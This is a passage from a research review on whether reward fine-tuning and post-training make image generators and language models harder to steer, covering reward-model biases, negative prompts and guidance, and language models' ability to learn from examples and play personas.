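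Guo and colleagues also checked whether tuned models fail because they can't find a suitable starting point. They took pictures that Nano Banana had made ugly as requested and asked DanceFlux and Flux Krea to rework them under the same unconventional prompt. Both models made the pictures more conventional, even though they already had the requested look. HPSv3 scores rose by 3.13 points for DanceFlux and 2.18 for Flux Krea. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the reward step, because neither model was fine-tuned from the other.

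Their examples of social criticism have the same problem. Given a prompt about the horror of war, DanceFlux produced a clean image that felt warm or even happy. The poster by Guo and colleagues describes 100 pairs of pictures from socially critical prompts, in which DanceFlux softened the message and Flux Krea kept it. They declined to measure how critical each picture was, because they consider any such number unreliable, and published the pictures for readers to inspect. The examples are suggestive, but the comparison relies on the researchers' own reading of the images.

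### What the reward models score highly

The experiments with generators don't show why DanceFlux avoids anger, so Guo and colleagues examined reward models' scores. They gave several reward models the rewritten request and both pictures, and counted how often the picture the judge had chosen as more faithful got the higher score. Random guessing would match the judge 50% of the time.

| Scoring model | Faithful picture scored higher |
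|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 97% |
| CLIP-L | 91% |
| PickScore | 85% |
| HPS | 84% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| MPS | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | 57% |
| HPSv3 | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP were trained only to match pictures with captions, and several reward models were made by training one of them further on human preferences. ImageReward, for example, builds on BLIP but gave the higher score to the picture that was faithful to the prompt much less often than BLIP did. This suggests that such models can match these prompts to pictures, and that preference training gave other qualities more weight.

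HPSv3 did worse than guessing at picking the image that matched the prompt. Scoring against a prompt for poor lighting, little background detail and heavy noise, it gave 0.17 to the image that fit and 11.56 to a clean image made from the plain caption. On pairs of faces that differed only in expression, it scored the happy face higher in 81% of cases when the prompt specified anger, compared with 4% for BLIP.

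PickScore usually scored the faithful picture higher, and SD3.5M-PickScore, the model trained on it, fulfilled requests about as often as before. The tilt predicts this result, though a single pair of models can't establish the rule.

The way developers collect preferences helps explain these biases. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that annotators for the HPSv2 series ranked pictures on quality first and fit to the prompt second. Under that rule, an attractive picture that ignored the prompt would rank above an ugly one that followed it. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers also required annotators to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This filtering makes the labels more reliable but also removes pictures on which tastes differ.

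Some biases work against polish. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models built on CLIP and BLIP give unfairly low scores to richly detailed pictures. CLIP measures how closely a picture's content matches the prompt, so details the prompt doesn't mention can lower the score. When Ba and colleagues trained a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on CLIP's score, its average rating from an aesthetic predictor fell from 6.29 to 5.18. In their example pictures, training on PickScore added detail but distorted style and color. The bias is far from absolute, though, since PickScore ranked the more detailed picture higher in about 75% of their test pairs.

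### Paintings and photographs

Guo and colleagues also scored existing art, using a language model's factual description of each work as the prompt. HPSv3 gave Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while Nano Banana's pictures from plain captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3. Roughly 10,000 paintings from the LAPIS dataset scored well below AI-generated images on average, and some reward models scored them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberately unconventional looks, including painterly blur and ghostly double images, and the examples they show all score far below zero.

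These figures are striking, but they are weaker evidence about control than they seem. Most reward models were trained only on AI-generated pictures, so real paintings fall outside their training data. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause of the low scores doesn't matter, because training on the score will penalize the style anyway. That doesn't quite follow, because the tilt compares outputs for the same prompt, and adding 10 points to every score for that prompt leaves the optimum unchanged. If a user asks for an Expressionist figure on a bridge, a score of 5 for a good Expressionist picture does harm if a glossy photograph scores 12 for the same request, but not if the photograph scores 3. Unlike the average scores of paintings, the tests with pairs of pictures make this comparison.

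### Attractive faces

Work on portraits comes closest to tracing one bias from people's choices through the reward model to the generator. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Even between the two real faces, participants tended to rank the one they found more attractive higher. The effect persisted but was weaker when the instructions asked about image quality instead of aesthetic preference.

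To look for the same bias in reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits along 40 attributes, such as age, hair color and face shape, and measured how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with scores from PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). The correlation was weaker for ImageReward (0.30), perhaps because its annotators were told to focus on fidelity and fit to the prompt and weren't asked for their personal taste. HPSv3's scores also correlated with attractiveness in unedited photographs, so flaws in the editing can't explain the whole result.

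Mannering and colleagues then fine-tuned two generators by reward backpropagation, one with HPSv2.1 and the other with PickScore, which isolates the effect of the reward step. In both models, the faces became more attractive on average during training, and noticeably younger and more female. But the prompts did not ask for unattractive faces, so this shows a change in the models' defaults, not a failure to follow instructions.

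The experiment used ReNO, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise to raise the finished picture's score. The prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and a separate network rated attractiveness from 0 to 1. PixArt-α initially followed the prompt, with an average rating of 0.15, but after 20 steps of optimizing the noise for HPSv2.1, the average was 0.87. SDXL-Turbo initially followed the prompt less well, and its average rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

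HPSv2.1 received the prompt as input throughout, yet its score kept rising as the image moved away from the prompt. Fine-tuning on HPSv2.1 would push the weights in a similar direction for this prompt, but how far they would move is unclear, since fine-tuning averages over thousands of prompts and may include a KL penalty. The missing experiment is to ask a model for an unattractive face before and after fine-tuning it on HPSv2.1.

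Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to study race and gender. They chose starting noise that would produce, for example, an Asian or a Black doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then optimized the noise for different reward models. Among pictures that started with a non-White person, a classifier labeled the person White in 89% after optimization with HPS and 76% with ImageReward. As a control, they optimized for fine visual detail without any learned reward, and most people kept their original classification. PickScore changed race much less often but made pictures more sexual. The share that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe rose by about 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

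The doctor prompt doesn't mention race, so these changes don't violate any instruction. They affect the range of people a user gets by default, which is closer to within-prompt diversity than to obedience. Abdel Magid and colleagues also compared scores for matched pictures of people of different races. HPS and ImageReward generally scored pictures of White people highest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest", so the higher scores don't depend on the prompt being positive.

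Mannering and colleagues removed much of the attractiveness bias from the scores with a simple correction. They estimated how much attractiveness adds to a score and adjusted for it. On faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is meant for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. If a user asks for an unattractive face, the score needs to take that request into account rather than ignore looks.

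None of these experiments compares a model's images before and after reward training when the prompt names an artistic style, such as Fauvism or woodcut, or a rare object. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,984 images generated from prompts about beauty, including features such as small lips that people often see as undesirable. But it studies how finished systems portray beauty, not what reward training changed. The evidence on unusual styles is therefore mostly about visual faults, facial expressions and attractiveness. Reward training might erode a model's ability to draw a famous style with thousands of examples in the pretraining data less than its ability to draw "flat, harsh light", but these studies don't test this.

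### Flux Krea's narrower taste

Flux Krea was trained on preferences, yet it fulfilled 78% of the requests, more than any other model in its family. This suggests that preference training does not by itself stop a model from drawing unusual styles. Black Forest Labs (BFL), which makes the Flux models, developed Flux Krea with the company Krea to avoid the oversaturated "AI look" and produce more realistic and varied pictures. BFL's *FLUX.1 Krea* announcement (2025) calls the model "opinionated".

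Krea's team argued that popular aesthetic scores had helped create that look. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes their finding that LAION Aesthetics, a predictor often used to select training images, favors women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures. The team also considered a model tuned on "global" user preference second-best, because an average of many tastes may suit nobody. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) summarizes their approach as covering as many kinds of image as possible in pretraining, including bad ones, and then deliberately narrowing the model to a chosen look in post-training.

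Flux Krea is better at following requests for other styles even though it has a strong style of its own. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations: Flux Krea started from a less aligned version of Flux and was itself only lightly aligned, or its more particular style left more of the unconventional range intact. The comparison can't show which is right. A simpler possibility is that Flux Krea's natural light and muted color happen to be closer to the dim, drab pictures in the test. If so, it might do less well when asked for something garish.

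Krea's later work keeps the same outlook. Lee, Millon and colleagues (2026), in the *Krea 2 Technical Report*, say that many image systems have converged on a narrow set of default looks. They keep most blurry pictures in the pretraining data, since blur can be a deliberate choice, and use quality scores only to remove extremely poor images. They also argue that an undesirable picture with an accurate caption is useful because it teaches the model what the undesirable thing is. Krea still relies heavily on preference data, which it collects in-house from people who know the model well and uses to train an aesthetic reward model. The report doesn't compare how the system responds to unusual requests before and after the preference stage.

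### Is a popular default a reasonable choice?

Guo and colleagues think DanceFlux and HPSv3 do what their developers trained them to do, which is to favor what most people like. Their objection is moral. They argue that an image generator is a creative tool that extends the user's agency, so when it replaces an explicit request with something more popular, it puts the developer's values in place of the user's. They borrow the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses it when a simple number, such as a step count or a grade average, displaces the richer value it stood for. They also worry about what they call reversed alignment, in which people who keep getting glossy pictures gradually learn to want them.

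*We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment* (2026) argues that fitting models to present taste suppresses new movements in art, since these often begin with rejection. For example, a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s would have given Manet's *Olympia* a low score, and that score would have accurately reflected the taste of the time. This complaint differs from Guo and colleagues' because it concerns whether a model would ever come up with something like *Olympia*. A model could fail at that and still paint a flat, harshly lit nude when asked.

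One reply is that a product needs some default. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" hasn't specified light, color or composition, and will probably be happier with an attractive picture than a random one. Lee and colleagues, who want more variety, concede that systems with a polished default make effective production tools. Popularity is a sensible guide when a developer knows nothing else about the user, and people with other tastes can say so or choose another model.

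Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They allow that a system may follow general preferences by default, as long as it drops them when the user explicitly asks for something else. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the language of the debate suggests. They call the softening of critical images a kind of censorship, for example, but their definition of censorship doesn't require intent. A developer could still defend overriding some explicit requests if making the model obey them worsened its default output, since most users would then be worse off.

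The test gives little support to that defense. On plain captions, Nano Banana's pictures averaged about 12.1 on HPSv3, almost the same as Flux Dev's 12.2, and it fulfilled 99% of the unusual requests. Flux Krea also averaged about 12.1, and BFL reports that people rated it on a par with the company's closed model FLUX1.1 [pro]. Nano Banana may have needed far more resources, so the comparison doesn't show that it is easy to build a model that follows unusual requests. But the same model can produce conventionally attractive pictures by default and depart from that style when asked. A popular default is reasonable when the user types "a face", but that doesn't justify drawing a smile when the user types "an angry face".

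## Do negative prompts still work after reward fine-tuning?

A user who asks for an angry face and keeps getting a smile can try a negative prompt, which names what the picture should not contain. Reward fine-tuning could weaken this control by making the model's predictions for wanted and unwanted pictures more alike, or by producing a model that runs without the calculation that uses the negative prompt.

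No published study appears to have measured how well the same model follows negative prompts before and after reward tuning, so the case for the first kind of damage rests on the mechanism and on indirect evidence. The second kind is easy to confirm, but it often comes from distillation, a way of making models faster, rather than from reward training.

### What guidance does with a negative prompt

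Negative prompts exist because many image models handle the word "without" badly. Given the prompt "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", the open model Stable Diffusion will almost certainly draw a mustache (Koulischer, Deleu et al., 2024, *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*). The usual remedy is to leave the mustache out of the main prompt and type "a mustache" as a negative prompt.

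At each denoising step, classifier-free guidance runs the network twice on the same noisy picture. The first run receives the user's prompt and predicts a velocity, v_pos. The second run, often called the negative branch, receives the negative prompt, or an empty prompt if the user hasn't typed one, and predicts v_neg. The sampler combines them:

v = v_neg + w(v_pos − v_neg)

Here w is the guidance scale. When w is above 1, the result lies past v_pos, in the direction away from v_neg. The formula can also be written as w·v_pos + (1 − w)·v_neg, so at w = 4 the sampler takes four times v_pos and subtracts three times v_neg.

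Now suppose that fine-tuning changes the two predictions by Δpos and Δneg. The guided prediction changes by

w·Δpos + (1 − w)·Δneg

If both predictions change by the same amount, the guided one changes by that amount too, and the difference that gives the negative prompt its effect is intact. If the negative prediction moves towards the positive one, the difference shrinks and the negative prompt loses force. (The formula is exact for one step from the same noisy picture. Over a whole run, the pictures from the original and tuned models drift apart.)

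In a simplified example, a single number measures how polished a prediction is. Before tuning, the prompt "a portrait" gives 0.6 and the negative prompt "blurry, amateurish" gives 0.1. At w = 4, the guided value is 0.1 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.1. After tuning, the two predictions are 0.8 and 0.7, and the guided value is 0.7 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.1. Both predictions have become more polished, but the guided result is less polished because the negative prediction rose more, shrinking the gap that guidance multiplies from 0.5 to 0.1. These numbers are invented, and real predictions don't have a single axis for polish.

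The same thing can happen when someone uses "glossy" as a negative prompt to get less polish. If the predictions before tuning are 0.6 for the portrait and 0.9 for "glossy", the guided value is −0.3. If tuning moves them to 0.8 and 0.95, the guided value rises to 0.35 and the picture stays fairly glossy. A negative prompt such as "mustache" might still work as before, since tuning could make both predictions glossier without changing how they differ around the upper lip.

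### How reward training changes the two predictions

Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, examine most closely what reward training does to each branch. They used public models trained with reinforcement learning and the models those started from, which isolates the reward step. They froze each starting model and added fixed vectors to its internal activations, chosen to make the model imitate its reward-tuned version. For six image models, this recovered 90% to 96% of the gain in reward.

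On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Meral and colleagues used separate vectors for the prompted and empty-prompt runs. The two sets pointed in similar directions, so reward training had pushed both runs roughly the same way. The model gained more reward when they fitted vectors for the prompted run alone than when they used both sets. When they took both sets but added only the empty-prompt vectors, the rewards for human preference and legible text both fell.

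This is what the formula predicts, because Δneg enters with a negative weight. It supports the idea that a negative branch with the same taste as the positive one works against the reward. But the experiment used only an empty prompt in the negative branch, and similar directions don't show whether the difference between the branches grew or shrank. (The model tuned on PickScore also produced a narrower range of pictures from an empty prompt.)

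### Training the negative branch separately

*Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui et al., 2025) argues that preference training has neglected the negative branch of guidance. Guidance needs one prediction of what people like and another of what they don't, but developers train a single set of weights towards what people like and use them for both predictions.

The first test used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 tuned with DPO. The standard setup used the DPO weights in both branches. In the alternative, the negative branch used a blend of 60% DPO weights and 40% original weights, which undoes part of the tuning. With the same random seeds, preference models more often gave the higher score to the alternative's pictures.

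Their full method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains a second set of weight changes on reversed preferences. For DPO, they swap the preferred and rejected pictures in each pair. For methods with a reward model, they replace a score R between 0 and 1 with 1 − R. They use the resulting weights only in the negative branch.

The two branches still have to resemble each other. If their noise predictions were independent, guidance at w = 4 would multiply the variance of the result by 25 (4² + 3²). Wang and colleagues therefore mix some of the ordinary preference tuning back into the negative weights. Too much separation between the branches makes pictures blurry or unnatural, while too little has no effect.

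NPO raised the average PickScore of the DPO-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 20.98 to as much as 21.58. Ten times as much DPO training reached only 21.05, while one round of DPO plus one of NPO reached 21.47 with a fifth of the compute.

These gains show that the negative branch can be improved, but not that preference training had damaged it. If preference training had caused damage, NPO should help tuned models more than untuned ones. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, NPO raised PickScore by 0.51 for the original model and, for the DPO version, by 0.45 or 0.60 depending on a training setting. On the larger SDXL, it raised PickScore by 0.26 for the original model and only 0.12 for the DPO version.

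A follow-up method, *Self-NPO* (2025), raises a further doubt about the explanation because it uses no preference data. It trains the negative branch on the model's own pictures, which tend to be slightly worse than real ones, so the training weakens the model in a controlled way. To save computing time, it stops generation partway and trains on the network's estimate of the finished picture.

| Model | Score | No separate branch | Diffusion-NPO | Self-NPO |
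|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | PickScore | 22.06 | 22.25 | 22.26 |
| SDXL | HPSv2.1 | 28.04 | 28.98 | 28.24 |
| SDXL after DPO | PickScore | 22.57 | 22.69 | 22.67 |
| SDXL after DPO | HPSv2.1 | 29.76 | 30.48 | 29.83 |

On PickScore, a negative branch that is simply a weaker model does about as well as one trained on reversed preferences. The blended weights in the first experiment may also have helped partly because they made the model weaker, not because they removed its preference for polished images. On HPSv2.1, reversed preferences have a clear advantage, so training on what people dislike seems to help beyond just weakening the model.

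However, a worse negative branch can also make pictures worse. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of pictures degraded the model's predictions for an empty prompt, which also harmed the pictures it generated from ordinary prompts. Replacing those empty-prompt predictions with another pretrained model's improved the pictures. The fine-tuning in that work didn't involve rewards.

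The larger problem for controllability is that Diffusion-NPO and Self-NPO both report how much people or preference models like the pictures, and a higher PickScore doesn't show that putting "glasses" in the negative prompt removes the glasses. NPO might even make some requests harder to satisfy, such as one for a blurry, badly lit photograph. Its negative branch uses a second set of weights that leans towards qualities most people dislike, so guidance pushes away from those qualities whatever the user types.

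### Models that run without guidance

At w = 1, the formula reduces to v = v_pos. The negative prediction has a weight of zero, so the negative prompt can't affect the picture, however well the network encodes it.

Reward training can lead to guidance being switched off. In *DiffusionNFT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained SD3.5M without guidance throughout. Like Flow-GRPO, their method learns from both high-scoring and low-scoring pictures. They regard guidance as a cruder version of the same process, in which the negative branch takes the place of the low-scoring pictures.

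On the GenEval test of objects and counts, SD3.5M scored 0.24 without guidance and 0.63 with it. After training on five rewards, it scored 0.94 without guidance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward training can teach a model what guidance does or replace guidance.

That is true of guidance when it is used to raise scores. But a negative prompt also lets the user choose what to avoid in each picture, whereas here the rewards determine that during training. A user could still switch guidance back on and give the network a second prompt, but the model wasn't trained to make useful predictions from that prompt. None of the eight scores in the main comparison involves a negative prompt.

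Reward fine-tuning doesn't have to remove guidance. Flow-GRPO keeps it, so SD3.5M models tuned with this method still accept negative prompts in the usual way.

Distillation removes guidance more directly. Developers train a fast model to match a slower model's output in a few steps, or with one run of the network per step. The fast model can learn to imitate pictures made with guidance, and it then doesn't need a negative branch.

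The Z-Image models show how easily distillation and reward fine-tuning can be confused as causes of lost negative-prompt control. The model card for *Z-Image*, from Alibaba's Tongyi-MAI team, describes an undistilled model with full guidance, 28 to 50 steps and "Robust Negative Control". Z-Image-Turbo, a faster version, takes 8 steps. In *Prompting Guide*, a discussion on Turbo's download page, the developers say that it "does not use negative prompts at all" because it is a distilled model that doesn't rely on guidance.

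Turbo has also had reward training, since its developers combined distillation with reinforcement learning, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Z-Image-Turbo*. Comparing the two models therefore can't separate the effects of these steps on, for example, diversity, which the card rates as high for Z-Image and low for Turbo. The developers' explanation is enough to account for negative prompts, however, because a model that runs without guidance ignores them whether or not it was trained with a reward.

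Flux Dev is a similar case. Meral and colleagues describe it as guidance-distilled, with a single run of the network per step, so it lacks the usual negative-prompt input. Reward training therefore can't have removed that input from DanceFlux and PrefFlux, the reward-tuned versions that Guo and colleagues tested on requests for unattractive pictures.

### Putting the negative prompt back

Switching ordinary guidance back on often fails in a distilled model. After a single large denoising step, the positive and negative prompts may give completely different estimates of the finished picture, and extrapolating from the positive estimate away from the negative one severely distorts the image. *Normalized Attention Guidance* (Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) introduces NAG, a training-free method that moves the calculation inside the network to avoid this.

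NAG works in the attention layers, where each part of the picture takes in information from the prompt. It computes the output of a layer with the ordinary prompt, Z⁺, and with the negative prompt, Z⁻, and then extrapolates:

Z̃ = Z⁺ + φ(Z⁺ − Z⁻)

Here φ sets the strength and corresponds to w − 1 in ordinary guidance. Two safeguards keep the result close to values the network can handle. The first sums the absolute values of Z̃ and Z⁺ at each position and scales Z̃ down if the ratio of its sum to that of Z⁺ exceeds a limit. The second averages the scaled result with Z⁺. When Chen and colleagues removed both safeguards, quality fell quickly once φ exceeded 5.

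Chen and colleagues show NAG removing glasses, a tiger and a realistic style from pictures by Flux Schnell, a four-step model. In another example, a woman in a flowing dress gradually disappears as φ rises, leaving only the dress. NAG also works on Flux Dev, so it may well work on DanceFlux, but they don't report testing it there. On Flux models, NAG adds 87% to the time for each step, not much less than the 100% that ordinary guidance adds. It adds much less on some other models, such as 13% on SANA.

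The examples are better evidence about control than the measured improvements. The study's main comparison used the same negative prompt throughout, "Low resolution, blurry". With this prompt, NAG raised Flux Schnell's score for matching the main prompt from 31.4 to 32.0 and its ImageReward score from 1.03 to 1.10. These scores show that NAG can improve pictures in general, but they don't measure how often it removes what a user names. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that NAG sometimes fails to suppress a concept fully.

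### Measuring obedience to negative prompts

*VSF* (2025), an earlier paper by Guo and Shan Du, measures more directly whether pictures follow negative prompts. They generated pictures with three guidance methods, including NAG, and had people score 722 of them. A picture got 1 if it fully followed the negative prompt, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it didn't follow it at all. They used the ratings to develop an automatic judge, since existing ones make mistakes. If the negative prompt is "door", a judge may penalize an open entrance with no door in it. *VSF* compares guidance methods, but it doesn't compare the same model before and after reward training.

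Testing whether negative prompts still work after reward fine-tuning requires the untuned model as a baseline, because negative prompts are unreliable even without reward tuning. Koulischer and colleagues trace part of the problem to the constant guidance scale. If the negative prompt is "mustache", the push away from mustaches should be strong when one is starting to form and fade when there is no sign of one, but ordinary negative prompting uses the same scale throughout. Their alternative multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the image will contain the unwanted feature. The factor is about 0.01 when p is 1% and 9 when p is 90%.

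SD3.5M and its PickScore-tuned version would suit a direct test, since both are public and run with guidance. Researchers could choose prompts that reliably produce some feature in both models' pictures, name that feature in the negative prompt, and count how often it disappears from each model's pictures at the same guidance scale. The test should cover both objects, such as glasses, and looks, such as glossy lighting. If reward training mainly pushes the two guidance branches toward the same look, negative prompts about looks should lose more of their effect than those about objects.

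## Are language models harder to steer after post-training?

Users steer a language model mostly through text, either by telling it what to write or by showing it examples. Post-training usually makes models better at following instructions, but it often makes them worse at picking up an unfamiliar pattern from examples.

### Two uses for examples

If a prompt contains three film reviews labeled positive or negative, followed by an unlabeled fourth, the labels mainly show the model which task to perform, since it can already tell praise from complaint. Predicting how one person will answer a survey question from their answers to ten others is different, because the model has to adjust to a person who may not answer as most people do. Sorensen and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability.

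Sorensen and colleagues built Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, to test in-context steerability. In many tasks, the model predicts one person's opinions or ratings. In others, it sees poems in a particular format, or random draws from an unknown distribution, and is scored on how well it predicts the next one. Each test contains a description and a series of examples, and the model predicts each example from the ones before it.

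The experiment compared the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used three prompt formats for each post-trained model and kept the best result, but used only one for the base models, which slightly favors the post-trained models.

| Test | Comparisons | Worse after post-training | No significant change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks, accuracy | 76 | 35 | 33 | 7 |
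| Steering tasks, loss (Gemma and Qwen) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Steering tasks, loss (Llama) | 25 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Free-text steering tasks, loss | 144 | 117 | 25 | 2 |
| Standard capability tasks, accuracy | 24 | 2 | 13 | 8 |

(In both accuracy rows, the published counts add up to one less than the total.)

The capability tasks used the same procedure, so the post-trained models had not simply become bad at using examples. Two of the seven gains in the first row came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

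The drop in accuracy is often small. Sorensen and colleagues set aside five multiple-choice tasks to test their own training method. On these tasks, the post-trained models were less accurate in nine of 15 comparisons and more accurate in six, usually by less than three percentage points.

### What the loss adds

When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 42.1% before post-training to 40.4% after, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Loss here is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's real answer, so confident mistakes increase it sharply. The rise is equivalent to giving the real answer a probability of 1.7% instead of 22%.

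Some of this increase may reflect overconfidence rather than a failure to learn from the examples. Two models could make identical predictions of a person's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and be right 60% of the time, but one always gives its prediction a probability of 60% and the other always gives 99%. The overconfident model's average loss would be 1.85, compared with 0.67 for the other.

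In the "number game", people see a few numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge whether another number fits it too. Qwen predicted these judgments about as accurately after post-training as before (71.0% against 69.8%), but its loss rose from 0.70 to 1.28. Giving every answer a probability of 50% would have produced a loss of 0.69.

Overconfidence is still a steering problem for anyone who wants many samples. If a model puts 99% on one answer, nearly all of a hundred simulated respondents will give that answer. In a separate test, Sorensen and colleagues described a population or a random process to each model and compared the model's probabilities with the true proportions. The post-trained models were further from those proportions in 20 of 21 comparisons, with the exception of Llama on an urn-drawing task.

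All of these tests compare a base model with a fully post-trained one, so the results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, DPO or any other reward step. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to override, or may focus too heavily on tasks with one right answer, but they test neither idea. Their method, Spectrum Tuning, is also post-training and mostly preserves the base model's steerability, so post-training doesn't have to make models harder to steer.

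### Playing a respondent and predicting a poll

A post-trained model may predict a poll's results well but imitate its respondents poorly. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested both abilities in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey of Americans. To test imitation, they had the model answer interview questions in its own words as a member of a group, such as Republicans, and used another language model to sort its replies into the survey's answer options. To test prediction, they asked the model directly what share of the group would choose each option.

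The table shows the average Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so lower is better.

| Model family | Playing respondents: base | Playing respondents: post-trained | Predicting the poll: base | Predicting the poll: post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
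| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Two of the three post-trained models did worse as respondents than spreading the answers evenly over the options, which would give an error of 0.582. Their replies were also much more alike in wording than the base models' replies, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common.

The post-trained models responded too strongly to the group they were told to represent. They made the differences between groups about twice as large as in the real survey, so a user who asks for a conservative respondent gets something closer to a caricature. The base models shrank the differences to about 70% of their real size. On a second measure, which ignores the order of the options, the base models did better than an even spread across the options in only 11 of 21 comparisons.

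Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations. A post-trained model may act as an assistant playing a respondent, so the same assistant character shapes every reply. Or post-training may simply make outputs less random, with no such character involved. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it compares whole post-training pipelines rather than isolating reward fine-tuning.

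Other work suggests that the effect depends on how much people disagree. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, base models were generally more accurate on questions that divided people, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agreed. Accuracy for individual respondents can hide a lack of variation in a model's answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), GPT-4o and a version of Tülu 3 70B trained with DPO and on survey data both showed no variation in their answers to one question. Both still scored 79% because most people had given the same answer.

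### Taking a stated position

The evidence is more favorable to preference training when the prompt names the position to take. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, gave models personas that combined a demographic group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, and the steerability score is the share that GPT-4 judged to support the requested opinion rather than its opposite.

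Models with only supervised fine-tuning averaged 81.1%, compared with 87.8% for models trained with DPO and 90.3% for those trained with RLHF. The RLHF models were Llama 2-Chat, whose training data differed from that of the other models, so the data could also explain their lead. Comparing Tülu 2 with and without DPO comes closest to isolating the effect of preference training. Neither comparison includes a base model.

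DPO made the Tülu models easier to steer and their statements less varied. The table gives the models' scores for political personas with an unusual combination of group and opinion, and the average semantic distance between statements across all personas.

| Model | Statements supporting the requested opinion | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning | 63.8% | 0.522 |
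| Tülu 2 7B, with DPO | 69.5% | 0.431 |
| Tülu 2 70B, supervised fine-tuning | 75.6% | 0.535 |
| Tülu 2 70B, with DPO | 81.5% | 0.478 |

The two results are compatible because the steerability score doesn't measure variety. A model could write the same sentence 50 times and score 100%. That would be enough for someone who needs one argument for higher military spending, but useless for simulating the range of reasons liberals might give for it.

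The gains were also uneven, with the RLHF models improving most on opinions associated with liberals and women. Across all models, steerability was 9.7% lower for personas whose opinion was unusual for their group, and the models sometimes gave the stereotypical opinion even when explicitly told to take the opposite one.

Liu and colleagues found little sign that a model's own survey answers predict where steering will fail, even though the failures look like a strong default overriding the prompt. When given a persona, a model was easier to steer towards the opinion it had chosen on the original multiple-choice question only 51.5% of the time. Stereotypes about the persona's group seem to matter more than the opinion the model gives without a persona.

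Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* that a model's default behavior affects how easily prompts can steer it. Many models were already skewed on the persona traits tested, and prompts often moved a trait more easily in one direction than in the other. *STEER-BENCH* (2025) used questions and answers from 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities and found that larger models were better at adopting a community's views from examples. Neither result shows what post-training changed.

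### Changing one thing without changing another

A user who asks for a more difficult text may not want a more formal one. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) measures such side effects by scoring every text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed rules compute all four scores, so no language model has to judge them.

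The scores place each text at a point in space. If z₀ is the original text, z* is what the user wants and ẑ is the model's rewrite, the steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ. Chang and colleagues divide this error into two parts:

- Miscalibration is the error along the direction the user asked for, divided by the size of the requested change. (It has nothing to do with the calibration of a model's confidence.)
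- Orthogonality is the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the change the model actually made. It measures side effects.

Suppose a text scores 0.3 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants to raise difficulty to 0.7 and leave formality alone. The model's rewrite scores 0.6 for difficulty and 0.7 for formality. Difficulty is 0.1 short of the requested 0.4 increase, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality rose by 0.3 and the whole change has a length of about 0.42, so orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

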